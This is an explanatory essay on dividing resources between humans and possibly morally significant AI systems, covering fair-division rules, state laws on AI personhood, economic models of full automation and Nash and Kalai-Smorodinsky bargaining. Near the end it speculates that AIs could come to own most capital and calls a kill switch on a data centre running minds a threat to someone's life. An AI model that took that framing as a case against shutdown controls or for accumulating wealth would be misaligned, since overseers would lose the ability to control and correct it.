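# How to Divide Resources Fairly Between Humans and Artificial Minds

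## What is being divided, and who has a claim

Dividing resources between humans and artificial minds is a problem in political philosophy and economics. The question is what share of the world's wealth and of the resources of space each side should get if some AI systems come to have interests that count in their own right. A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, as a person does and a hammer does not. Here, "artificial mind" means an AI system or other digital being that has moral status, at least for the sake of argument, and with it some claim on resources.

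Theories of fair division grew up around people, such as heirs, business partners or fellow citizens, who need roughly the same things, live about equally long and cannot copy themselves. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that many moral intuitions and practices depend on such facts, which need not hold for digital minds. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and a digital mind could live on much less than a human needs.

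### Income, capital and what nobody owns

An offer of "half" to humans means little until someone says half of what.

Income is the flow of earnings that people and firms receive in a year from wages, profits, rent and interest. Capital is the stock of things that produce this income, such as land, factories, power stations and the data centres on which AI runs. Nobody yet owns the resources of other stars and galaxies, or the sunlight that misses the Earth, which receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

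The choice between dividing income and dividing capital can matter more than the choice of percentage. Suppose each side receives half of a capital stock of 100, the stock earns 5 percent a year, and humans spend their earnings while the artificial minds reinvest theirs. After fifty years the artificial minds hold about 573 and humans still hold 50, or 8 percent of the total. If humans instead received half of each year's income, their share of income would stay at half. Defenders of the one-off split can say that the humans chose to spend, but this defense is weak if humans have to spend to live and the minds hardly do.

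Computers are harder to divide fairly than factories because a data centre is capital to its owner but also something like a body to a mind that runs on it, and almost nobody would include human kidneys among the resources to be divided. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds and use the hardware to run newer ones that earn more. A rule that treats every computer as ordinary capital may therefore also determine which minds continue to exist.

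Unowned resources are different because nobody made them and nobody has a history of holding them. A company that builds solar collectors around a distant star has added something, but it did not produce the starlight. Arguments from past effort or inheritance are therefore weaker for these resources. Shulman and Bostrom see a danger for humans even if everyone respects existing property. Some artificial minds might be super-beneficiaries, meaning beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can, and these could have the stronger moral claim to natural resources that humans had expected to use.

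### The parties

The simplest approach is to treat humans as one party and artificial minds as the other. The human share is then the fraction of the resources that goes to all humans combined. This fraction doesn't show how the resources are distributed among people, so a human share of 30 percent could feed everyone or belong to thirty people.

Treating the artificial minds as a single party is also a simplification, though it has precedent. In their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model conflict between humans and AI systems as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs", the way theorists of war treat a whole country as one player. They leave open how to tell one AI system from another, but suggest that millions of copies with identical goals amount to a single decision-maker if they can coordinate.

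Researchers disagree about whether any artificial mind has moral status now or soon will. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade, and the AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current neural networks are unlikely to host consciousness because of their architecture. They add that even if a frontier system were conscious, its consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that this problem gets worse as such systems come to work in swarms. By contrast, Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, point to researchers such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who think that AI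 might be conscious or become so. Even knowing whether an AI is conscious might not settle its moral status, since on some accounts a being that pursues goals can have moral status without being conscious.

We can study fair division without first settling that dispute, by assuming that some artificial minds have claims. That leaves open how many do and how strong their claims are. Anyone who thinks no machine could ever have a claim can read the results as conditional on this assumption.

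### The legal position today

Humans currently get everything. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, AI systems have neither rights nor duties and are the property of whoever creates them. The owner may copy, modify, limit or destroy the system at will, and courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. An AI system cannot earn anything for itself, because its owner owns all of its time, and whatever it produces is income to some person, firm or government. American lawyers have not settled whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else, as Alexander and Caviola note, but none of those things can hold property.

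Several American states have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a law aimed mainly at rights for nature and animals. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a chapter of the state code, forbids any court, legislature or local council to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. Its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of an individual and also those of "a person other than an individual", the category to which a corporation belongs. Utah thus denies AI even the limited legal personhood that lets a company open a bank account.

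According to the summary on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a Tennessee measure that became law in April 2026 changed the state code's definition of "person" to exclude artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine.

Alexander and Caviola count similar legislation in 12 states since 2022. The newer bills, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, list specific things an AI system may not do, including owning property. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In Kentucky, a lawmaker has requested a bill for 2027 because she does not want defendants to be able to blame an AI system for a crime, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from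 responsibility*.

These statutes change little in the short run, since AI systems had no rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola argue that the statutes' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood case by case. They think the bans are premature and hard to undo. According to The Regulatory Review essay, none of the state measures it covers has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. When that essay appeared in June 2026, a court challenge to Utah's law by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, was still pending. Salib and Goldstein instead want the law to give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, chiefly for human safety.

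A proposal in Delaware comes closest to giving an AI system money of its own, but the AI would manage the wealth without having any claim to it. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes a company that an AI agent would manage without directors or employees. The company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A "member", either a human or another firm, would provide the capital and hold something like a shareholder's stake. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a news report on the same draft, the agent would own the assets, but Fasken's more detailed account names the company as the owner. Delaware's legislature can take up the bill when it returns in January 2027.

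### Five candidate rules

If artificial minds did have claims, someone would need a rule for meeting them. Five candidates cover most of the ground:

1. Bargaining from threat points: each side starts from what it would get if there were no agreement, its threat point, and a formula divides the surplus, which is whatever the agreement makes available beyond that.
2. Pay for contribution: each side receives what its work, or its property, adds to total output.
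3. Allocation by need or by capacity for welfare: resources go to those who need them most, or to those who can turn them into the most well-being.
4. Equal shares: everyone with a claim receives the same amount, whatever they have done and whatever they need.
5. Envy-free division: a split is acceptable when nobody would rather have another party's bundle than their own.

### Resources, welfare and the 100-unit example

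Some of these rules count resources and others count welfare, meaning how well things go for whoever holds the resources. Welfare doesn't always rise in proportion to resources. A second house helps a family less than the first did, and a tenth helps hardly at all. Economists call returns diminishing when each additional unit is worth less to its holder than the one before, and linear when each unit is worth the same.

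We can compare the rules using a small example in which humans and artificial minds split 100 units. Humans value x units at the square root of x, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Artificial minds value y units at y, so each extra unit adds the same value.

| Units to humans (x) | Units to artificial minds (y) | Human welfare (√x) | Artificial minds' welfare (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
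| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 75 | 5 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first unit given to humans adds 1 to their welfare and the last adds about 0.05, while every unit given to the artificial minds adds 1 to theirs.

The human curve flattens because of biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that people can live only so long, feel only so much joy and have only so many children, so extra resources eventually stop helping. An artificial mind can spend extra resources on hardware to run more copies or think faster, and a mind that runs twice as fast gets twice as much life into each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom call the gains from speed "close to linear" at low speeds, but each further gain takes more resources as the technology nears its limits, so the straight line for artificial minds is an approximation.

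The straight line also describes the group more than any one mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on the paper, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, then offer the number of digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. Even if the group outweighs humanity, it doesn't follow that any one member does. The objection is fair, but the 100-unit example still holds. Suppose each mind needs one unit and gains nothing from a second. A hundred units then support a hundred minds, and the total benefit still rises in a straight line.

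More resources could also support more people over a long enough time, so the human curve fits a population of roughly fixed size. Some humans and some artificial minds will be exceptions. A human who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist has close to linear returns. An artificial mind that only wants somebody to press a certain red button, an example from Shulman and Bostrom, gains nothing from more resources once someone has pressed it.

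The square root also assumes that returns diminish fairly slowly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, given the wealth digital minds could create, 0.01 percent of all resources might be at least 90 percent as good for ordinary humans as having all of them. On the square-root curve, that share gives humans only 1 percent of the maximum benefit.

A division is efficient when no one can gain unless someone else loses. Giving each side 40 units and wasting 20 is inefficient, but every row of the table is efficient, including the first, in which humans get nothing. When there is a single resource that both sides always want more of, efficiency rules out only waste. It rules out more when there are several goods and the sides want different ones. If humans want farmland and artificial minds want sunny desert for solar panels, splitting both kinds of land evenly leaves both sides worse off than a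 trade would.

### Which rules must compare welfare

The scale of the welfare numbers in the table is arbitrary, so the maximums of 100 for artificial minds and 10 for humans don't show that artificial minds can reach ten times the welfare humans can. In the standard theory of choice, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, multiplying all of someone's welfare numbers by a constant changes none of that person's choices. The numbers represent how one party ranks its own options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Comparing the numbers across parties requires a further assumption.

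If a rule maximises total welfare, the division it recommends depends almost entirely on that assumption. When the two welfare columns are added as they stand, the total is greatest if humans get a quarter of one unit. Multiplying the human numbers by ten, so that each side's welfare runs from 0 to 100, would not change any human's choices, but the total would then be greatest if humans got 25 units, a hundred times as many.

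Allocation by need or by capacity for welfare always requires comparing the two sides' welfare. Equal division and division by contribution do not, because the first counts units and the second counts output. Envy-free division doesn't either, since each party judges all the bundles by its own standards. The best-known bargaining rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, also works without comparing welfare, though some of its rivals require it. But avoiding these comparisons can cause other problems. Shulman and Bostrom observe that methods which give every set of preferences equal weight may count a digital thermostat for as much as a complex mind, while weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right".

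### The test for every rule

Most people today get their share of output by working for it. The test for all five rules is what share humans get once an extra hour of human work adds nothing to output, or, in economists' terms, once the marginal product of human labour has fallen to zero.

Human labour may never lose all its value, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it could keep some for much longer than many people expect. But wages could become too low for humans to live on well before they reach zero. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this could happen if owners keep copying digital minds until a mind's wage only just covers its running costs.

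The answer also depends on who is allowed to own property. Under today's law, the human share would stay at 100 percent even if no human worked again, because the machines' earnings would go to their owners. A human who owned no machines might receive none of those earnings.

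## What happens to human income when machines can do all the work

Economists usually model automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether a firm would do better to use a person or a machine for each one. Under full automation, machines could do every task. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after AI by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, defines full automation more exactly as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and for high wages, but their work would not be necessary.

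### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what full automation does to wages. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, wrote it as a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference volume.

He assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can replace a person, though the amount may be too large to be worth using. He also assumes that the economy's total computing power, including the energy that drives robots, grows without limit. The first assumption covers even work where people value the human touch. In his account, a machine therapist might need enormous computing power to make up for not being a person, but some finite amount would be enough.

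Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if it is essential to growth, meaning that output can't grow forever unless the supply of that work, or its price, also grows without limit. He gives producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as likely examples. He calls other work supplementary. People value hospitality, crafts and the work of judges, for example, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of them.

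The number of workers in the model is fixed, while machine capacity keeps growing. If only people did some bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until using machines for it became profitable. Machines therefore end up doing every bottleneck task, sometimes alongside people. This holds even though the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why countries gain by specialising and trading, might seem to reserve some essential tasks for humans. Restrepo argues that if humans and machines divided the essential tasks between them, the output of the machines' tasks would keep growing while the output of the humans' tasks stayed fixed.

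Before this point people and tools multiply each other's value, as hands and hammers do. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A × (Q + cH)

where Q is total computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to replace one worker at the hardest task (for a computer) that the worker can do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Output is now linear in computing power, with no diminishing returns.

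A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing the worker saves, A × c. Employers won't pay more, because a machine would do the job for that amount, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. People in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than A × c, because firms would automate those jobs if the wage were higher.

Suppose 100 workers earn $40,000 each before automation. Afterwards, the computing that could replace one of them would produce $60,000 of output a year.

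| Computing power, in workers it could replace | Wage per worker | Total wages | Total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before automation) | $40,000 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 100 | $60,000 | $6 million | $12 million | 50% |
| 900 | $60,000 | $6 million | $60 million | 10% |
| 9,900 | $60,000 | $6 million | $600 million | 1% |
| 999,900 | $60,000 | $6 million | $60 billion | 0.01% |

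Every worker is 50 percent better off than before, while the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, falls toward zero. If half the workers stopped working, output would halve in the first row but drop by only 0.005 percent in the last, which is what Restrepo means by saying that we won't be missed.

Wages can also rise while the labour share falls under less extreme conditions. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, in a competitive economy, the amount of capital per worker determines the labour share that maximises wages. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

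The labour share would collapse only with far more computing power than exists today. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and cites a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. He cites a long-run ceiling on computing power of 10^54 operations a second. Ten billion brains perform at most 10^28, so at that ceiling the labour share would be practically zero.

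### Could wages fall?

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up below their pre-AGI level. If a small group of workers left for a "no-AGI zone" and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they earned before. In a competitive economy, no such move would raise total output, so these workers must already be adding at least as much where they are.

This result covers total wages, so particular workers can still lose. It also assumes that only labour and computing are scarce. If the zone needs farmland, it has to outbid the machine economy for it. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that we own the land as well as our labour. This is reassuring only as long as humans own the land.

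Wages on the way to full automation also depend on what limits it. If the limit is computing power, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is know-how, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages jump up and down. A worker whose last task falls to machines always takes a pay cut, because the premium for being the only way to get that task done disappears.

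### When a person is economically unproductive

Workers in Restrepo's model are unnecessary but still productive. Strictly speaking, a person is economically unproductive when the marginal product of their work is zero, so that nobody would pay for it. This is a stronger condition than a wage too low to live on or a labour share near zero, which means only that wages are small relative to total income.

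Restrepo's equation can't meet the strict condition because it assumes that each hour of human work adds a fixed amount. Real production may not work that way. In a June 2026 discussion, Patel argued that firms will organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow, so including a human could cost more than the human adds. Trammell agreed, and noted that a person who does a tenth of a job can reduce the speed or quality of the other nine tenths. In that case the marginal product of human work is zero or negative, and people could fall back on the no-AGI zone only if they had land for it.

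### Whether people will pay extra for other people

Restrepo's model lets enough computing make up for the missing human. Many people would disagree about singers, nurses or priests. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could overturn the usual result. He supposes that a person's welfare is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

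where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of welfare and human services at most 1. Prices follow the welfare that one more unit brings. With L fixed at 1, the labour share is about 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. People get their fill of machine-made goods, so the price of those goods falls faster than the quantity rises, while human services stay scarce.

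Having built this case, Trammell argues that it will probably fail:

- Human services aren't the only scarce thing. Beaches and historical artefacts stay scarce too, and weapons, lawyers and marketing can hold their value however many there are, because what matters is having more than a rival.
- Enjoying human work takes time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not want the concert even for free. Wages themselves could reach zero by this route.
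- Some buyers never have enough. A utilitarian who could turn capital into happy artificial minds would always want more capital, and in principle one such person, getting steadily richer, could drive the labour share to zero.
- Inventors keep coming up with new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers.

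Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs work on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *What will be scarce?* He concedes that labour's share of income may shrink but thinks it will stay substantial. He expects spending to move into what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value, such as teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent today, because people who could buy food cheaply spent the rest of their money on other things. He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 percent.

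Imas and Trammell both cite a study by Joachim Hubmer. He found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, which favours Imas. He also found that the American labour share fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital, which is Trammell's point. An auction of art prints can show what people prefer among the goods on sale now, but not what they would choose over goods that nobody has invented yet. In the discussion with Patel, Imas accepted that the labour share goes to zero if machine-made goods multiply fast enough and human services don't.

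### Slow automation and the data so far

In other models, human income stays up for much longer because machines never take over every task. Jones and Tonetti find that even when machines do most tasks, output is still limited by "weak links", the tasks done by humans, who improve slowly. Because these tasks are scarce, they command high prices. The low price of automated work also helps support human income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers do a huge number of tasks but take up a tiny share of household budgets.

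In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new work for people appears, or about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income can stay above zero even as the human share of tasks shrinks to nothing, as long as machines raise the value of the remaining human work fast enough. But in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve at each task as data accumulates and eventually take over every task, and capital's share of income grows even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The results differ partly because the models make different assumptions about how machines improve, how easily one task can substitute for another and whether new work for people appears.

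Current statistics can't settle what will happen to human income when machines can do all the work. For centuries, about 60 percent of income has gone to wages. Economists disagree about whether that share has recently fallen, partly because the accounting rules have changed. Imas said in June 2026 that one had to "squint" to see any effect of AI in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of American jobs, apart from somewhat slower hiring of junior software developers. He added that nobody has good data on how demand responds to price, or on which jobs are appearing and disappearing.

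A deeper problem is that all the figures we have come from economies that need workers. Trammell pointed out in the same discussion that nothing has yet been completely automated. Capital earns only around 50 percent of the value of American computers and electronics if we count the labour that goes into the machines and materials throughout the supply chain.

### From earning to owning

If wages become a negligible part of income, people's incomes depend on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated hammers, there were fewer workers per hammer, so each hammer became less useful and wages rose. Robots that work without people would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

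Trammell and Patel measure current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of those shares and the poorer half hold 1 percent. Many poorer families own a house instead, which is of little use for making robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more and can invest in private companies that others can't, so the gap would keep widening. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with underused labour. Trammell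 and Patel propose a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share is plausible, but that it would reach 100 percent only under very specific conditions. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 percent a year for postponing consumption. If AI hardware also loses 30 percent of its value a year because better models replace it, new machines must earn 33 percent a year or nobody will build them. The labour share can fall to zero only if returns stay at least that high however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 percent of income. This objection also applies to Restrepo, who assumes that computing power grows without limit.

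This is a good objection, and the answer depends on numbers nobody has. If robots can build more robots quickly, returns could be far above 33 percent. Albrecht makes one mistake, which is to say that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's equation they are perfect substitutes, and the wage falls only to the cost of the machine's time.

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. Savers who can't get the return they want will consume instead, firms will have fewer machines, and wages will fall. This matters much less near full automation, when wages are no longer a large part of income. He grants that there would then be little left to tax except capital, consumption and land. Land and other natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, so taxing them alone wouldn't raise much revenue.

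### Ways to spread ownership

How to distribute the money is a separate question from how to raise it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals for distribution by how much control each gives people over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
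| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Only through voting for governments that tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares that the state owns | The state votes the shares on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares and collect dividends wherever the firm moves |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device attached to particular equipment | They can direct it, shut it down or destroy it |

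Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switch may sound cartoonish, but there is a reason for it. Workers could once strike, which may be part of why democracies came to look after them. People who live on government payments have no labour to withhold. But rich countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value, especially the old, and that support need not end.

People could also buy shares with cash payments. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital instead: people may save too little, widely held capital protects everyone from domination by a few owners, and a large fund can make investments that small savers can't. Per-head payments are also difficult if some recipients can copy themselves.

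### If the machines own their earnings

Nearly all of this work assumes that the owners are human. In Restrepo's model, the income from computing goes to "owners of computing resources", and he asks how to share it among people, perhaps by treating computing power as a public resource like land. Suppose instead that the computing in the table's fourth row, enough to replace 9,900 workers, runs artificial minds with a legal right to what they earn. Of the $600 million in output, human workers earn $6 million and the machines produce $594 million.

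This right is worth little if humans still own the hardware, because the minds have to rent computing power to run, and in a competitive market the rent equals what the computing produces. They earn $594 million, pay all of it in rent, and the human share of income stays at 100 percent. Only a mind with skills that nobody could copy would have something left over. If the minds own half the hardware, humans get $303 million, or 50.5 percent. If the minds own all of it, humans get only their $6 million in wages, and their share is 1 percent, falling towards zero as computing power grows. Each worker still earns $60,000, more than before automation, as long as the minds don't also own the land and bid up the price of food.

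Ownership could shift to AIs even if humans start out owning everything. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with those who start out rich, save the most, and invest for the fastest long-run growth. An AI that costs little to run is well placed to save. In the June discussion, Patel argued that selection would favour firms and agents that prefer growth to buying human services, even if none were hostile to humans. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AIs will come to own nearly all capital, because fast technical change keeps creating new kinds of it and AIs will be the first to understand them. The reader gives an argument but no evidence, though the same process favours rich investors over poor ones today.

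The redistribution proposals also change if artificial minds have moral status or own property. A kill switch on a data centre is a bargaining chip when the machines inside are property, but it threatens someone's life if a mind with moral status runs on them. A tax on hardware that pays a dividend to every human is a transfer among humans as long as humans own the hardware. Once artificial minds own some of it, the tax also moves money from them to humans. Both groups have a claim to that money, and they have to agree on the rate.

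## Bargaining solutions: how a fair agreement is calculated

If humans and artificial minds have to agree on that tax rate, or on any other division, we can treat them as two bargainers and calculate what a fair agreement would give each side.

A bargaining problem consists of the agreements the two sides could reach and the threat point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. We can write any agreement as a pair of numbers, its value to humans and its value to artificial minds. In the 100-unit example, an agreement that gives humans 25 units is the pair (5, 75). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that both sides get nothing if talks fail, so the threat point is (0, 0).

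Bargaining theory uses utilities, which have a more exact meaning than "welfare" because they represent how a party chooses between gambles. If humans value x units at √x, they are indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100 units or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. Artificial minds with linear returns would need 50 units for certain to give up the same coin toss.

### Nash's solution

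Nash set out conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. In words, they are:

- Efficiency: the two sides never pass up an agreement that both would prefer.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks exactly the same from both sides, both sides gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one side's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become impossible, but the chosen one is still possible, the choice stays the same.

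Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the threat point. In the 100-unit example, that means maximising √x × (100 − x).

| Units to humans | Human gain | Artificial minds' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 75 | 375 |
| 33.3 | 5.77 | 66.7 | 385 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 50 | 354 |
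| 75 | 8.66 | 25 | 217 |

The product peaks where 100 − x = 2x, which gives humans 33.3 units. If both sides had linear returns, the product would be x × (100 − x) and each side would get 50.

The proof explains why the product matters. Scale invariance lets us divide all the human utilities by 5.77 and all the artificial minds' utilities by 66.7, so that the agreement at 33.3 units is worth 1 to each side. On the new scale, the two sides' utilities add up to at most 2 in any possible agreement. (If they added up to more, a mixture of that agreement and the 33.3-unit agreement would have a product above 1, but 1 is the highest possible product.) All of these agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical problem in which the two utilities can add up to 2 but no more. Efficiency and symmetry together require the rule to give each side 1 in the larger problem. The real problem is the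 larger one with some agreements removed, but the agreement worth 1 to each side is still there, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick it in the real problem too.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Critics attack independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other condition. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, finds it most appropriate when an arbitrator proposes the agreement, since a single sensible chooser wouldn't switch from tea to coffee on hearing that there is no juice. But when two parties bargain with each other, an option that neither expects to get might still affect what each feels able to demand.

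The condition can also lead to odd results. Suppose the best possible outcome for each side is worth 100, and the best compromise gives both sides 75. Nash's rule picks the compromise. Then a new technology makes better agreements possible. These lie on a straight line between an agreement worth 100 to humans and nothing to artificial minds and one worth 70 to humans and 100 to artificial minds. For any amount the artificial minds get, humans can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule now picks the agreement that gives artificial minds 100, and humans fall from 75 to 70.

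Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that there is also a unique solution if efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are kept but monotonicity replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the version of monotonicity Vartiainen gives, if the set of possible agreements grows while the most a side could get stays the same, that side must not end up worse off. The resulting solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the technology example, both sides go from 75 to 76.9.

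In the 100-unit example, the maximum utility is 10 for humans and 100 for artificial minds. If humans receive x units, the rule sets √x/10 equal to (100 − x)/100, which gives humans 38.2 units. Each side then gets 61.8 percent of its maximum utility.

The proof resembles Nash's. It starts by rescaling the utilities so that each side's maximum is 1. It then uses a smaller, symmetrical problem that contains only the two extremes, the agreement worth 0.618 to each side, and mixtures of these and no agreement. In this smaller problem, efficiency and symmetry require the agreement worth 0.618 to each side. The real problem adds more agreements without changing either maximum, so by monotonicity neither side can end up with less than 0.618. Neither can get more unless the other gets less, so each side also gets 0.618 in the real problem.

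In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would keep the largest concession any party makes as small as possible. He measured each concession as a fraction of the distance between that party's best outcome and its starting point. With two parties, this normally means that both concede the same fraction. In the 100-unit example, each side gives up 38.2 percent of its maximum, which is the same division the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule produces.

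The choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't consistently favour either side. Suppose human returns were linear up to 90 units and humans had no use for more. Nash's rule would still give them 50 units, because the cap only removes agreements the rule wouldn't have selected. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give them 47.4, because the cap lowers the most they could gain. If humans could use only 20 units, Nash's rule would give them all 20 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give them 16.7. In either case, artificial minds that could use unlimited resources would get the rest.

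The two rules also behave differently with more than two parties. Suppose the artificial minds split into two rival factions, each with linear returns in its own units. Nash's rule gives humans 20 units and each faction 40. If one faction leaves with its 40 and the others bargain again over the remaining 60, humans still get 20 and the other faction still gets 40. Vartiainen shows that Nash's rule can be derived without independence of irrelevant alternatives, using this kind of stability together with efficiency, scale invariance, continuity and equal treatment of the parties. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives humans 17.2 units and each faction 41.4. If one faction leaves with its 41.4, humans can reopen the talks and get 22.4.

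With three or more parties, equal fractions can waste resources. If one faction wants something that nobody else wants, holding it to the same fraction as everyone else helps no one. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends and modifies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for any number of parties. A rule of this kind first raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

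### Why the two sides' welfare never has to be compared

The scale of each side's utilities doesn't affect the result under either rule. If we multiply all the human utilities by 1,000, every Nash product also rises a thousandfold, so the peak stays at 33.3 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses only fractions of each side's own maximum, and these don't change. We can therefore apply both rules without knowing whether a unit of human utility is worth as much as a unit of an artificial mind's.

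Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small items. In the best deal Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't show that Bill did better, because doubling all the values Jack assigns to the items would turn his 5 into 10 without changing who gets which items.

Scale invariance is usually justified on the grounds that utility numbers are only a way of writing preferences down. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that its consequences go well beyond this. Suppose two people bargain over 50 poker chips worth one cent each, and then the chips become worth two cents to one of them. The utility numbers have changed because the situation has changed, but a scale-invariant rule still divides the chips in the same way.

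This matters a great deal for super-beneficiaries. If one unit of resources supported a thousand happy artificial minds instead of one, the human share would still be 33.3 units, as long as the minds' returns stayed linear. Humans don't lose resources just because another party is better at turning them into happiness. A utilitarian would object that the rule then forgoes an enormous amount of welfare. A rule that equalises the two sides' welfare would require comparing welfare between them, which these bargaining rules avoid.

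### Why diminishing returns cost humans

Humans get a third rather than half because the shape of a utility curve affects the division, even though its scale doesn't. If each side starts with 50 units and one unit moves from humans to artificial minds, the humans' utility falls by about 1 percent and the artificial minds' rises by 2 percent, so the product of the two goes up. The product keeps rising until moving one more unit would lower the humans' utility by the same percentage as it would raise the artificial minds', which happens when humans have 33.3 units.

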